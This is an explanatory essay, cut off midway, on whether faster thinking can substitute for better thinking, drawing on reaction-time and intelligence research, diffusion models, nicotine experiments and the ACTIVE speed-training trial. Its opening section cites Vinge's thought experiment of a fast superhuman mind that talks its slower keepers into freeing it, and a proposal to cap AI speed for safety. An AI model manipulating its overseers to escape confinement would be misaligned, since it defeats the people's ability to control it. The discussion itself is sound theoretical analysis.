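# Does Faster Thinking Substitute for Better Thinking? Evidence from Reaction Times and Inference-Time Compute

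## What it means to think faster and to think better

A person or a machine can get better at solving problems by taking the same steps faster or by taking better steps. Serial speed is the number of steps a thinker completes per unit of time when each step uses the result of the one before. Quality of thinking is how much each step contributes to a correct answer, regardless of how long the step takes. For example, a chess player gains speed by calculating the same moves in half the time, and gains quality by no longer wasting calculation on bad moves. The gain in quality often makes the player finish sooner too, which is one reason people confuse the two.

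The evidence on how far speed can substitute for quality comes from research on reaction time and intelligence, attempts to speed people up, tests with extra time, games such as chess and poker, language models given more computation, long research problems, the 2010 stock-market crash, and the supervision of AI agents.

### Vinge's dog and Bostrom's two kinds of superintelligence

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge raised the question in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) while discussing whether people could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked the reader to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Ten years for the prisoner would be about five minutes for the masters, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually think of "helpful advice" that led to freedom. He used the term "weak superhumanity" for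 the advantage of a mind that is at an ordinary human level but runs faster.

"Strong superhumanity" would be more than a faster mind, and Vinge illustrated this with a dog whose mind runs enormously faster than normal: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" The expected answer is plainly no, though Vinge added that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up. The example relies on intuition, which is easy to apply to a dog but gives little guidance for comparing a fast mediocre mathematician with a slow excellent one.

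The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished thinking faster from thinking better in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". (Bostrom's third category, collective superintelligence, consists of many smaller intellects working together.) Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) quote these definitions in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*. They propose capping a machine's operations per second at the human level for safety, but concede that a capped machine could still be superintelligent in quality.

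*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's main illustration of speed, a whole brain emulation, which is a computer model detailed enough to do what a brain does. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that speed is equivalent to 40,000 hours at human speed, or about four and a half years without sleep.

### Why extra time is a test of speed

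That calculation rests on an identity. Suppose a thinker completes *s* steps a minute and has *T* minutes before a deadline. It completes *s* × *T* steps. Now make it *k* times faster, or leave its speed alone and give it *k* times as long:

(*k* × *s*) × *T* = *s* × (*k* × *T*)

Doubling a student's thinking speed allows the same number of steps as doubling the time. If the steps are the same and come in the same order, the answer is the same too. An experimenter can therefore find out what the student would do at twice the speed under the original deadline by giving the student twice the time.

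The identity holds only if nothing outside the thinker limits the thinker's pace. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, an online essay, explores the exception using a room from a Japanese cartoon, where a year passes inside for every day outside. People in the room are in effect 365 times faster than everyone else. If they had an internet connection, a web page that normally loads in one second would take about six minutes to load for them. A team of programmers could make a year's worth of improvements to a phone's software in one outside day, but testing it with real users would still take as long as usual.

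The essay connects this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about tasks of which only a part speeds up. If thinking takes up a share *p* of a task and becomes *k* times faster, the whole task becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

times faster. When thinking is 90% of the work, a 365-fold gain in speed finishes the task only 9.8 times sooner, and infinite speed would finish it ten times sooner. The essay argues that an emulated brain would suffer less than people in the chamber, because it could communicate with the world and turn to other work while it waited. This helps its total output. It does nothing for a single task that is stuck waiting for a delivery or a blood test.

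Some outside events also impose a deadline that nobody can extend. A driver who sees a child in the road has to react before the car reaches the child, so a slow thinker can't compensate by taking more time.

The word "dependent" in the definition of serial speed also matters, because extra computers can't run dependent steps at the same time. Wilks (2019), commenting on superintelligence, found it hard to relate speed as such to any advance in a program's intelligence, since enough parallelism can always supply more speed. Parallelism does this for password guessing, where 365 computers get through as many guesses in a day as one does in a year. But extra computers can't work ahead on a simulation of protein folding, because each step starts from the result of the one before.

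### Ceilings and exchange rates

A thinker's ceiling is the hardest problem it can solve with unlimited time. Below the ceiling, more time can make up for worse thinking. The exchange rate is how many times more thinking it takes to match a given improvement in the thinker.

Quality needs an exchange rate with time because it has no natural unit. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, compares a thinker to a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster or by baking a better cake. "Twice as fast" has a clear meaning, but the guide points out that it is not obvious how to multiply quality by a factor. An exchange rate avoids this problem by expressing quality in units of time.

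Two imaginary solvers, Anna and Ben, face the same large set of problems. Anna has a 5% chance per minute of solving each problem. Ben has a 15% chance per minute on half of the problems and no chance on the other half. After *t* minutes per problem, Anna has solved a share 1 − 0.95^*t* of the set, and Ben has solved 0.5 × (1 − 0.85^*t*).

| Minutes per problem at the old speed | Same result in ten minutes at | Anna solves | Ben solves |
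|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | normal speed | 40% | 40% |
| 20 | 2 times the speed | 64% | 48% |
| 40 | 4 times the speed | 87% | 50% |
| 80 | 8 times the speed | 98% | 50% |

Anna and Ben look equally able on a ten-minute test. Doubling their speed adds 24 percentage points to Anna's score and 8 to Ben's, and further increases in speed add almost nothing to Ben's. No one could detect this difference from a single test with one time limit.

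The same numbers give exchange rates between quality and speed. Suppose a lesson raises the share of problems that Ben can solve at all from 50% to 60%. He now scores 48% in ten minutes, which took about twenty minutes before the lesson, so the lesson was worth as much as doubling his speed. A somewhat better lesson, which raises the share to 70%, takes his ten-minute score to 56%. No increase in speed could match that, because without a lesson Ben never gets past 50%, however long he works. Matching a modest improvement in quality can therefore take little extra time, even when matching a slightly larger one is impossible.

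A real thinker's chance of success changes from minute to minute, because thinkers build on earlier work or get stuck. It is also very hard to tell whether a solver has no chance or almost no chance. A solver with a one-in-a-million chance per minute would need about sixteen months of continuous work to reach even odds, so in any ordinary experiment it would appear to have hit a ceiling. At the speed of Bostrom's emulation, the same solver would reach even odds in 69 minutes.

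### Is quality only speed in disguise?

Perhaps every apparent limit on thinking is only a shortage of time. The best argument for this view comes from the theory of computation. Alan Turing argued in 1937 that a single programmable machine could carry out any algorithmic process. Scientific American's *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing* explains that this universality requires the right program and enough memory and time. A person with a pencil can follow a program's instructions by hand, so a person is also a universal computer, though a very slow one. On this view, a genius can compute exactly the same things as a slower thinker, only sooner.

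In *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), the novelist Greg Egan said that his 1988 Amiga could do anything a 2008 iMac could, except respond to outside events in real time, if its owner had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He suspected that minds are similar, and that with patience and a very large notebook humans could understand whatever a billion-year-old alien species had to tell them. The physicist David Deutsch made a related argument in Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, saying that all hardware limits on human thought are limits of speed or memory, and that people can add more of both.

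The argument is right about what a slow computer can carry out, but it assumes we already have the right program. On a hard problem, finding that program is most of the work. A patient clerk could follow every line of a proof of a great theorem, but someone has to come up with the proof first.

A reader who replied to Egan made the point with two chess programs, Chessmaster and Rybka. Both ran on the same hardware, but Rybka used it better and was about 400 points stronger on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for chess. A gap of that size means the stronger program should take about 91% of the points in a match.

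A universal computer could find the right program by trying them all, as its defenders can argue, but extra speed does little to make this search practical. Blind search is the purest case of speed without quality. Programs are strings of bits, and there are 2^*n* strings of length *n*. Each extra bit doubles the search, so doubling the machine's speed lets it search programs just one bit longer in the same time. A million-fold gain in speed adds only about twenty bits, while a page of plain text contains about 16,000.

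Deutsch allows that minds differ in more than speed. Patel objected that more than a fifth of American adults had scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people struggle to total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could have invented the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch attributed the difference to software, meaning the knowledge and habits of thought a person has acquired, and maintained that people could acquire what they lacked. He also guessed that an ape could run a human intellect if someone rewired its neurons finely enough. Similarly, in Vinge's aside about the dog, the rewiring has to come before extra speed can help.

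Memory is a further difficulty. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch argues that computers can make up for any shortage of it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. One critic in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion of the book, replied that real minds have finite memory, which limits the theories they can entertain. Another distinguished carrying out a calculation from understanding its result well enough to explain it and use it elsewhere. Neither reply proves that some ideas are forever closed to humans, but they show why a theorem about unlimited time and memory cannot settle what a particular thinker will manage in a given time; that has to be measured.

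### Terms for measuring people and language models

Psychologists report many measurements in standard deviations. A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average, calculated as the square root of the average squared difference between each person's score and the average score. IQ tests have an average of 100 and usually a standard deviation of 15, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

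A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two measurements rise and fall together. It is 0 when they have no straight-line relation and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. If the correlation is *r*, the straight-line prediction for people one standard deviation above average on one measurement is that they are *r* standard deviations above average on the other. The square of *r* is the share of the variation that this prediction accounts for. Patel, for example, cited a correlation of 0.3 between skull size and IQ. On that figure, people with skulls one standard deviation larger than average would score about 4.5 IQ points above average, and skull size would account for 9% of the variation in scores.

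Deutsch responded that correlations are everywhere, and his warning applies equally to speed. If quick people do better on intelligence tests, quickness might be the cause, or a healthy brain might produce both. Making people quicker and retesting them is a more direct way to find out.

A language model is a program that predicts text. During training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers inside the program until its predictions fit a huge body of writing. The model handles text in tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. For example, "unthinking" might become "un", "think" and "ing". The model produces one token at a time, adding each to the text so far before producing the next. Because each token depends on the ones before it, tokens per second are a reasonable measure of a model's serial speed.

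Inference-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer, rather than the computation used to train it. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of working before it answers instead of 1,000, it uses roughly ten times as much. This is like giving a student ten times as long to answer, because the model's parameters stay the same. Developers can also use the same amount of computation to generate ten 1,000-token answers, none of which builds on another.

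## Reaction time and intelligence test scores

Nobody can count the steps in a person's thinking, so psychologists estimate mental speed from reaction time, which is the time between a signal and the person's response. They use tasks so easy that almost nobody makes a mistake. If some people complete steps of thought faster than others, the difference should appear even in these tasks, where knowledge and ingenuity hardly matter.

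### How psychologists measure reaction time

In *Clocking the Mind* (2006), the American psychologist Arthur Jensen describes the console that he and many others used. It has a "home" button and up to eight response buttons, each six inches from it. A person rests a finger on the home button and hears a warning beep. After an unpredictable wait of one to four seconds, one of the response buttons lights up, and the person moves to press it. The reaction time is the time between the light turning on and the finger leaving the home button. The console times the movement to the response button separately, because it has little to do with test scores. A single reaction time is almost worthless as a measure of a person, so researchers average many trials.

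The experimenter can cover some of the buttons to leave one, two, four or eight possible signals. W. E. Hick found in 1952 that reaction time rises by a constant amount each time the number of possible signals doubles. Hick's law is

reaction time = *a* + *b* × log₂ *n*

where *n* is the number of possible signals, *a* is the time taken when there is only one, and *b* is the time added by each doubling. Jensen's university students had an *a* of 295 milliseconds and a *b* of 25. Eight is two doubled twice more, so log₂ 8 is 3, and the law gives 295 + 25 × 3 = 370 milliseconds for eight signals.

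These 588 university students had an average IQ of 120. The same calculation gives 428 milliseconds for 324 vocational students with an average IQ of 105, and 771 milliseconds for 104 sheltered workshop employees with an average IQ of 75. The groups differ in both parts of the formula. The workshop employees needed 96 milliseconds for each doubling, almost four times as long as the university students.

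### Jensen's hypothesis

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the statistical factor that summarises this tendency is called general ability, or *g*. Jensen hypothesised that people differ in *g* largely because their brains differ in the speed of elementary processing. Anderson (2017), in *Binet's Error*, compares this idea to computers running the same program on faster or slower processors. A faster processor would help with every task that involves computation, which would explain why scores on different tests are correlated.

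One possible reason speed would help on a test with no time limit is that information fades from memory while a person is still working with it. Someone multiplying two large numbers in their head may forget the first partial result before finishing the second, while a faster thinker would combine them in time. If so, doubling a person's speed would help more than doubling the time allowed, because extra time doesn't stop the fading. Writing down the partial results would remove most of this advantage.

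Jensen proposed, more specifically, that nerve cells' readiness to respond rises and falls, and that this cycle is faster in some people than in others. Everyone has a physiological lower limit on reaction time, and most responses are slower than that by varying amounts. Jensen therefore considered the variability of a person's reaction times more fundamental than their average. He acknowledged that no unified theory yet explained the link between reaction time and intelligence.

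Sceptics pointed out that frogs, pigeons and cats can react faster than people. Jensen called this a non sequitur, since species differ in brain circuitry and in how far nerve signals have to travel. His reply is a fair defence of a hypothesis about differences among people, but it assumes that the brains being compared have similar wiring. The hypothesis therefore doesn't cover Vinge's dog, whose mind is sped up but otherwise unchanged.

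### How strong the correlations are

People with shorter reaction times tend to score higher on intelligence tests, so correlations between the two measures are usually negative. In 1987 Jensen reviewed 15 samples totaling 1,129 people who had done the task with one to eight lights. The raw correlations were around −.2 and became slightly stronger as the number of lights increased. After statistical corrections, the correlation for the whole task was −.31 when larger samples counted for more and −.39 when every sample counted equally.

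The corrections addressed two problems. Jensen's samples had a narrower range of ability than the general population, which weakens a correlation in the same way that height predicts basketball skill poorly among professionals. An article in The Psychologist contrasts a raw average of −.22 from earlier reviews with −.49 in a representative sample of 55-year-olds. Measurement error also weakens correlations, and the usual correction is

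corrected correlation = raw correlation / √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

where reliability is the correlation between two measurements of the same people on the same task. A corrected figure estimates what researchers would find with perfect instruments, and it is only as good as the estimates of reliability that go into it.

Correlations from representative samples need no correction for a narrow range of test scores. In *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, Der and Deary (2017) used three groups originally drawn at random from the Glasgow area. Participants pressed a button when a zero appeared, and in a second task pressed whichever of four buttons matched a digit on the screen. All the correlations between their reaction times and their scores on a general intelligence test are uncorrected.

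| Age | People | One possible signal | Four possible signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 714 | −.27 | −.44 |
| 50 | 813 | −.30 | −.47 |
| 69 | 669 | −.32 | −.53 |

Reaction time to four signals accounts for about 22% (.47 squared) of the variation in scores among the 50-year-olds. Some of the gap between the two tasks' correlations with test scores comes from measurement error, since the one-signal task had a reliability of .67 and the four-signal task .92. Correcting the 50-year-olds' correlations for measurement error in both the reaction times and the intelligence test, which had a reliability of .92, gives about −.38 for one signal and −.51 for four.

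The intelligence test had 65 questions and a ten-minute limit, so working quickly was an advantage. This can't explain the whole relationship, because reaction time also correlates with scores on untimed tests. In one of the studies Jensen describes, Berkeley undergraduates took a difficult test of pattern puzzles with no time limit. Their scores correlated −.45 with the time they needed to judge whether statements such as "C after B" correctly described a row of three letters.

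The broadest review, *Intelligence and speed of information-processing* (Sheppard and Vernon, 2008), covers 172 studies and 53,542 people. It found that mental speed was reliably correlated with intelligence, and that on some measures the correlation tended to be stronger for more complex tasks. Der and Deary give its average correlations between reaction time and intelligence as −.22 for tasks with one possible signal and −.40 for tasks with eight.

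Combining many tasks produces higher correlations. Jensen and a colleague gave 100 undergraduates a large set of timed tasks and 11 ability tests, then found the weighted combinations of times and scores that correlated most strongly. The correlation was .57 after adjusting for chance, and .72 after also correcting for the students' narrow range of ability.

### Inspection time

A reaction time includes the time a person needs to decide how careful to be and to start moving a finger. Inspection time excludes both. To measure it, a computer flashes two vertical lines, one twice as long as the other, and then covers them with a pattern. The person says which line was longer and can take as long as they like to answer. The computer shortens the display after correct answers and lengthens it after mistakes, until it finds the shortest display at which the person is right at a fixed rate. In the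 version Jensen describes, the rate is 97.5% and the average inspection time is about a tenth of a second.

According to Anderson, reviews and meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier studies) estimate the correlation between inspection time and IQ at about .5 in size for the general population. Raw correlations in narrower samples tend to be weaker. The population figure is remarkably high for a task that requires no reasoning or quick response, and it is among the best evidence for Jensen's hypothesis. Critics reply that people may direct their attention to the lines differently, so a short inspection time could partly reflect a better strategy.

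### The missing correlation with the slope

In Hick's formula, the intercept *a* includes the time for seeing a signal and starting to move, while the slope *b* is the time added by each bit of uncertainty. The slope therefore seems to be a purer measure of speed, and in 1964 the German psychologist Roth proposed that it should track intelligence. An early study supported him, but Der and Deary note that later work found intelligence to be more strongly related to average reaction times, including the average for a single signal, than to the slope.

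A memory task gave a similar result. People saw one to seven digits and then judged whether a test digit had been among them. Each extra digit in the list added a constant amount to reaction time. Across five studies with 314 people, average reaction time correlated −.29 with intelligence, but the time added per digit correlated only −.06.

Jensen called this result troubling for any theory that makes processing speed an important part of intelligence. He attributed it to the low reliability of slopes, which researchers calculate from differences between noisy averages. He may be right, and the slopes in his three Hick groups differed in the expected direction. Still, the time per additional item is the measure closest to serial speed, and among individuals it has the weakest link with ability.

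### Why slow responses predict ability better

A person's reaction times vary from trial to trial, even on an easy task. Larson and Alderton ranked each person's reaction times from fastest to slowest and found that the slow ones correlated more strongly with intelligence than the fast ones. Psychologists call this the worst performance rule.

Schubert (2019), in *A meta-analysis of the worst performance rule*, pooled 23 datasets with 3,767 people. Reaction times correlated with cognitive ability at −.18 for the fastest responses, −.28 for average ones and −.33 for the slowest. Most of the change came between the fastest and the average responses, and *The Worst Performance Rule, or the Not-Best Performance Rule?* reports that Schubert suggested the name "not-best performance" rule. It also gives 95% confidence intervals of −.27 to −.08 for the fastest responses and −.41 to −.24 for the slowest,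 which overlap only slightly.

Dutilh, Vandekerckhove and colleagues (2017) found evidence against the rule in *A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule*. They had 916 people judge whether a grid contained more black or more white dots. They registered their analysis plan in advance, and the analyst made every modelling decision while the participants' ability scores were in scrambled order, so that no choice could favour a particular result. They measured ability by working memory, the capacity to hold and use information for a short time, and about two thirds of the participants were students, so a broader sample with an IQ test might have given a different result.

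Where the rule holds, it has more than one possible explanation. *A Differential–Developmental Model (DDM)* attributes it to lapses of attention. On this account, people of lower ability have longer lapses, but when they happen to be attending as the signal appears, they respond as fast as anyone. A slower brain could also produce the rule. Every reaction includes some time for the eye and hand, which makes up more of a fast response than of a slow one, so differences in thinking speed would show less clearly in fast responses.

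Jensen took the rule as support for his view that variability is fundamental, and claimed a nearly perfect correlation between people's average reaction time and their variability. Der and Deary found correlations of only .47 to .58. After they removed the variability predicted by average reaction time, what remained was almost unrelated to test scores, with correlations between 0 and −.12. Their measure of variability for the single-signal task had a reliability of just .20, too low to detect any but a strong relationship. The weak result is harder to dismiss for the four-signal task, where the reliability was .73.

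### The diffusion model

Averages discard much of the information in a set of responses, including the errors. In 1978, the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced the diffusion model, which applies to quick choices between two answers. It uses the full spread of correct and incorrect reaction times to estimate what happened between signal and response.

Suppose a person has to judge whether a screen shows more or fewer than 50 asterisks. The eyes first take in the picture. Evidence then accumulates, some of it for "more" and some for "fewer", because perception is noisy. The model represents the running total as a point that wanders between two thresholds, one for each answer. The person decides when the point reaches a threshold, and the hand then carries out the response.

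Four quantities govern this process. The starting point reflects any bias towards one answer. The distance between the thresholds, *a*, reflects caution, since a more cautious person waits for more evidence. (This *a* is unrelated to the *a* in Hick's law.) Non-decision time is the time spent seeing the stimulus and moving the hand to respond. The drift rate, *v*, is the average rate at which evidence moves the person towards the correct response.

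In the simplest version, the starting point is midway between the thresholds and the noise has size *s*. The chance of a correct response is then

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*av*/*s*²))

and the average decision time is

(*a* / 2*v*) × (2*P* − 1)

The table starts with a person who has a drift rate of 1, thresholds 3 apart and noise of 1, and then shows different changes to that person.

| Change | Correct | Average decision time |
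|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 1.36 seconds |
| Takes in the same evidence twice as fast | 95.3% | 0.68 seconds |
| Doubles the drift rate, with the same noise | 99.8% | 0.75 seconds |
| Doubles the drift rate and halves the distance between thresholds | 95.3% | 0.34 seconds |

In this model, a person who thinks twice as fast takes in both useful evidence and noise at twice the rate, so they decide in half the time with the same accuracy. If the drift doubles with no extra noise, the person can reach that accuracy in a quarter of the time. Doubling the quality of the evidence therefore saves as much time as making the person four times faster, because noise averages out slowly.

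In this model, more time can also compensate for weak evidence, because anyone with a drift rate above zero can become as accurate as they like by moving the thresholds further apart. A person with a drift rate of zero is guessing, so more time doesn't improve their accuracy.

The model provides another explanation for the worst performance rule. Lowering the drift rate delays the slowest responses much more than the fastest, so if drift rate is related to ability, the slowest responses should predict ability best. Researchers have repeatedly found that people with higher drift rates do better on tests of intelligence and working memory, and that people with a high drift rate on one task tend to have high drift rates on others.

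A higher drift rate can come from faster processing or from cleaner evidence, and researchers can't tell which from the drift rate alone. The table shows why this makes drift rate a doubtful measure of processing speed, although many researchers have called it one. Nobody can observe the units in which evidence accumulates, so researchers set the noise to a fixed value and express everything else relative to it. On that scale, the person who takes in the same evidence twice as fast has a drift rate about 1.4 times higher and thresholds that are closer together.

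### Separating speed from efficiency

Weigard, Molloy and colleagues (2026), in *The diffusion model's drift rate parameter primarily reflects efficiency, rather than speed*, separated speed from efficiency using a different model. In their model, evidence for each answer builds up separately, and the first answer to reach a threshold is chosen. Suppose evidence for the correct answer builds up at a rate of 3 and evidence for the wrong answer at a rate of 1. The average of the two rates, 2, is the overall speed. The difference between them, also 2, is the efficiency, meaning how well the person picks out evidence that bears on the task. Someone with rates of 4 and 2 would be faster but no more efficient, because the difference is still 2.

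They fitted both models to data from three groups: about 1,070 American adults aged 22 to 35, more than 9,000 American children aged 9 and 10, and 226 adults recruited online. The first two groups saw a series of pictures and judged whether each one matched a target or, in a harder version, the picture shown two places earlier. The online group did the asterisk task.

Efficiency correlated between .59 and .89 with drift rate, depending on the task, and speed only between .14 and .35. Weigard and colleagues then used both to predict scores on a broad battery of cognitive tests, which the first two groups had taken. These are the shares of variation in the total score that each accounted for:

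| Group and task | Efficiency | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, match to a target | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Adults, match to two pictures earlier | 20.5% | 0.2% |
| Children, match to a target | 14.8% | 0.3% |
| Children, match to two pictures earlier | 20.2% | 0.6% |

Speed also accounted for less than 1% of the variation in separate tests of working memory, mental flexibility and resistance to distraction. This weakens the idea that drift rate predicts intelligence because it measures raw speed. The figures of about 20% need more caution, because remembering the picture two places back is a test of working memory and resembles part of what the battery measures. In adults, efficiency on the easier task accounted for only about a quarter as much of the variation.

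Weigard and colleagues note that their conclusions depend on the two models describing reasonably well how people decide. The racing model fitted all the tasks well, but the diffusion model overestimated accuracy on the harder picture task. The link between efficiency and drift rate was also weaker in the online group. They also note that other researchers interpret the speed measure as urgency or arousal. If so, it may not measure how fast a brain can work.

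Some of what the analysis attributes to efficiency could come from speed. If a faster brain multiplied both rates by the same factor, 3 and 1 might become 6 and 2, which would double both the difference between them and their average. But if speed in this sense were the main source of ability, the average rate should predict test scores by itself, and it was only weakly related even to drift rate.

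Löffler, Frischkorn and colleagues (2024), in *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed of information uptake*, interpret drift rate the opposite way. They gave 148 people aged 18 to 60 tasks meant to measure executive functions, such as ignoring distractions, switching between rules and updating memory. They also gave them simpler tasks with few such demands, to separate control of attention from general processing. They concluded that performance on the executive tasks has nothing in common beyond the speed of information uptake, by which they mean drift rate.

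The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Löffler and colleagues asked whether the demanding tasks share an ability that the simple tasks lack, and concluded that both draw on a single general ability. Weigard and colleagues asked what that ability consists of. A person can gain evidence quickly by sampling faster or by getting more out of each sample, and only the model with two accumulators is designed to separate these. Its results favour getting more out of each sample (quality) over sampling faster (serial speed), at least for decisions that take about a second.

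### Why a correlation cannot settle the matter

None of these studies made people faster, so they can't show whether greater speed would raise test scores. Among Der and Deary's 50-year-olds, the average reaction time to four signals was 623 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 93. Given the correlation of −.47, people who respond in 530 milliseconds would be expected to score .47 standard deviations above average, or about 7 points on an IQ scale. If the whole correlation arose because speed produces ability, cutting an average person's reaction time by 15% would raise their score by about 7 points. The correlation would be the same if something else produced both speed and ability, but then the cut would not raise the score at all.

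A shared cause such as ageing can strengthen the correlation between reaction time and test scores. When Der and Deary combined their three age groups, the correlation for four signals was −.58, stronger than in any single group. Older people were slower and scored lower, so mixing the ages strengthened the correlation without changing how speed and ability were related among people of the same age. Adjusting for age weakened the correlation to −.49.

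Family background is a less likely explanation. Jensen describes a study that compared 36 gifted children with their siblings, who had grown up in the same homes. The gifted children reacted faster and scored higher, so differences in income or social class between families can't fully explain the link between reaction time and test scores.

Genes could still explain the link between mental speed and IQ, since siblings share only some of them. Sheppard and Vernon concluded that the link was largely due to correlated genetic factors. A twin study that Jensen cites tested whether inspection time influences IQ or the reverse. Neither explanation fitted the data, and the best one was that the same genes affect both. Such genes might, for example, improve both the insulation of nerve fibres and the connections between brain regions. In that case, a drug that sped up responses would not change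 the connections.

The range of speeds in these studies is also narrow. If the 50-year-olds' times followed a bell curve, about two thirds of them would fall between roughly 530 and 716 milliseconds, and the slowest of that group would take only about 1.35 times as long as the fastest. Even if the correlation within that range were entirely causal, it would be weak evidence about a mind running ten times faster. Researchers have used nicotine to test whether a small gain in speed improves thinking.

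## Nicotine and speed training as ways to make people faster

Nicotine shortens some reaction times within a single session, so researchers can test the same person at two speeds. If greater speed improves thinking, people should score higher on an intelligence test while the drug is acting.

### The nicotine experiment

In *Faster, but not smarter*, Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018) gave each participant nicotine through the skin in one condition and a placebo in the other. Because each person was compared with themselves, lasting differences between people, such as education, could not explain a change in scores. The experiment was double-blind, so neither the participants nor the staff testing them knew which one they were getting.

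In the memory task, participants judged whether a test item was in a list they had just seen. Schubert and colleagues timed the responses and recorded the P3, a positive voltage at the scalp that peaks about a third of a second or more after someone sees an item that matters to the task. Its latency, the delay before it appears, shows how soon the brain has evaluated the item and includes little of the time needed to press a button. Participants also took intelligence tests in both conditions.

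The figures come from a conference abstract by Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues, *Faster equals smarter*, which covers 47 participants.

| Measure | *F* | *p* | ω² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 5.29 | .026 | .08 |
| P3 latency | 7.32 | .010 | .12 |
| Intelligence test score | 3.25 | .078 | .05 |

The *p* value is the probability of a difference at least this large if nicotine had no effect, and researchers usually require it to be below .05. Omega squared (ω²) estimates the share of variation that the drug accounts for. Nicotine shortened reaction times and P3 latencies, but the *p* value for its effect on test scores was not below .05. Schubert and colleagues concluded that the results contradict theories in which greater speed causes greater intelligence.

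### What the experiment could have detected

That conclusion is stronger than the figures support. The estimated effect on test scores is more than half the size of the effect on reaction time, and 47 people is a small sample. When an experiment compares two conditions, the square root of *F* gives the difference between them in standard errors (a standard error is the typical error in an estimate). The difference was 2.3 standard errors for reaction time and 1.8 for test scores, and the threshold for statistical significance was about 2.0. Even if nicotine's true effect on test scores were 2.3 standard errors, the result of an experiment this size would fall short of that threshold about 40% of the time.

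The effect to expect is much smaller than that. In five earlier studies of this kind of memory task, average reaction time correlated −.29 with intelligence. If that correlation were entirely causal, improving reaction time by one standard deviation would raise test scores by .29 standard deviations. Assuming that reaction times and test scores are equally stable from session to session, nicotine should have raised scores by

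0.29 × 2.3 = 0.67 standard errors

An experiment with 47 people would detect an effect that small less than 10% of the time, and it would take roughly 800 people to detect it 80% of the time. If both measures correlate .8 between sessions, nicotine improved reaction time by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the predicted gain in ability is just under one IQ point.

The observed difference in test scores was therefore larger than the speed theory predicts, but whether it supports the theory depends on its direction. An *F* value doesn't show direction, and neither the conference abstract nor the journal abstract reports it. If scores were higher on nicotine, the experiment is weak evidence for the theory. If they were lower, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −3.8 to +0.2 standard errors, which excludes the predicted gain.

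### Smoking and withdrawal

An earlier study, *Smoking and Raven IQ* (Stough et al., 1994), did find that people scored significantly higher on Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test of difficult pattern puzzles, in a session when they smoked than in one when they did not.

People know whether they have just smoked, so expectation might have improved their performance. Stough, Mangan and colleagues added a sham-smoking condition to control for this in *Effects of nicotine on perceptual speed* (1995). Inspection time was shorter after a real cigarette than after sham smoking or no smoking. This makes expectation a less likely explanation for the gain in speed, but the experiment did not repeat the Raven test.

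Withdrawal is a more serious problem. Regular nicotine use changes the number and sensitivity of the receptors nicotine acts on, so a smoker who goes without it may perform worse than usual. According to the review *Phytochemicals for Improving Aspects of Cognitive Function and Psychological State*, much of the human research tested smokers who were abstaining, which makes a true benefit hard to separate from relief from withdrawal. Suppose a smoker solves 25 puzzles on an ordinary day, 23 after a night without cigarettes, and 25 again after smoking. The experiment would show a gain of two puzzles, even though the smoker did no better than usual.

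How much this matters depends on how long people abstained. *Chronic Cigarette Smoking*, another review, reports that withdrawal usually begins to affect mental performance 8 to 12 hours after the last dose. Even a night without cigarettes may do little harm to performance on some tasks. In *The Effect of Withdrawal and Intake of Nicotine on Smokers' Ability*, smokers judged whether numbers were odd or even while ignoring distractions. Overnight withdrawal did not significantly impair their performance, but smoking a cigarette afterward made them faster. The researchers call these findings preliminary.

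*Chronic Cigarette Smoking* also summarises a meta-analysis by Heishman and colleagues of nicotine's effects apart from withdrawal. In working-memory tasks, nicotine made people faster but not more accurate, which fits Schubert and colleagues' conclusion. But it improved accuracy in some tests of attention and short-term memory. Even a real rise in Raven scores might therefore come from better attention, with faster responses as a side effect.

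### Training people to see faster

Training can produce much larger gains in speed than nicotine, and these gains last for years. The largest trial is ACTIVE (Advanced Cognitive Training for Independent and Vital Elderly), which recruited 2,802 Americans aged 65 and over in 1998 and 1999. It randomly assigned them to training in speed, reasoning or memory, or to a control group with no training. Each course had ten sessions of 60 to 75 minutes, and some people later received booster sessions.

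In speed training, people locate and identify objects that appear on a screen for less and less time. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Cognitive Training* (Wolinsky, Vander Weg and colleagues, 2013) describes a newer version. A car or truck appears in the centre of the screen, and a Route 66 sign appears at one of eight places around it, with other signs at the remaining seven. The person then picks which vehicle they saw and where the Route 66 sign was. As they improve, the program shortens the display, adds more distracting signs and makes the two vehicles look more alike.

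Right after training, the speed group had gained about 1.5 standard deviations more than the control group on a similar visual test, while its reasoning had not improved. Rebok, Ball and colleagues, in *Ten-Year Effects of the ACTIVE Cognitive Training Trial on Cognition*, measured the groups again ten years later. These are the differences from the control group in standard deviations, where a positive number means a better result:

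| Training | Effect on speed | Effect on reasoning | Effect on memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.66 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Reasoning | 0.01 | 0.23 | −0.11 |
| Memory | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.06 |

Only 44% of the participants remained after ten years, mainly because many had died, but the groups lost people at similar rates.

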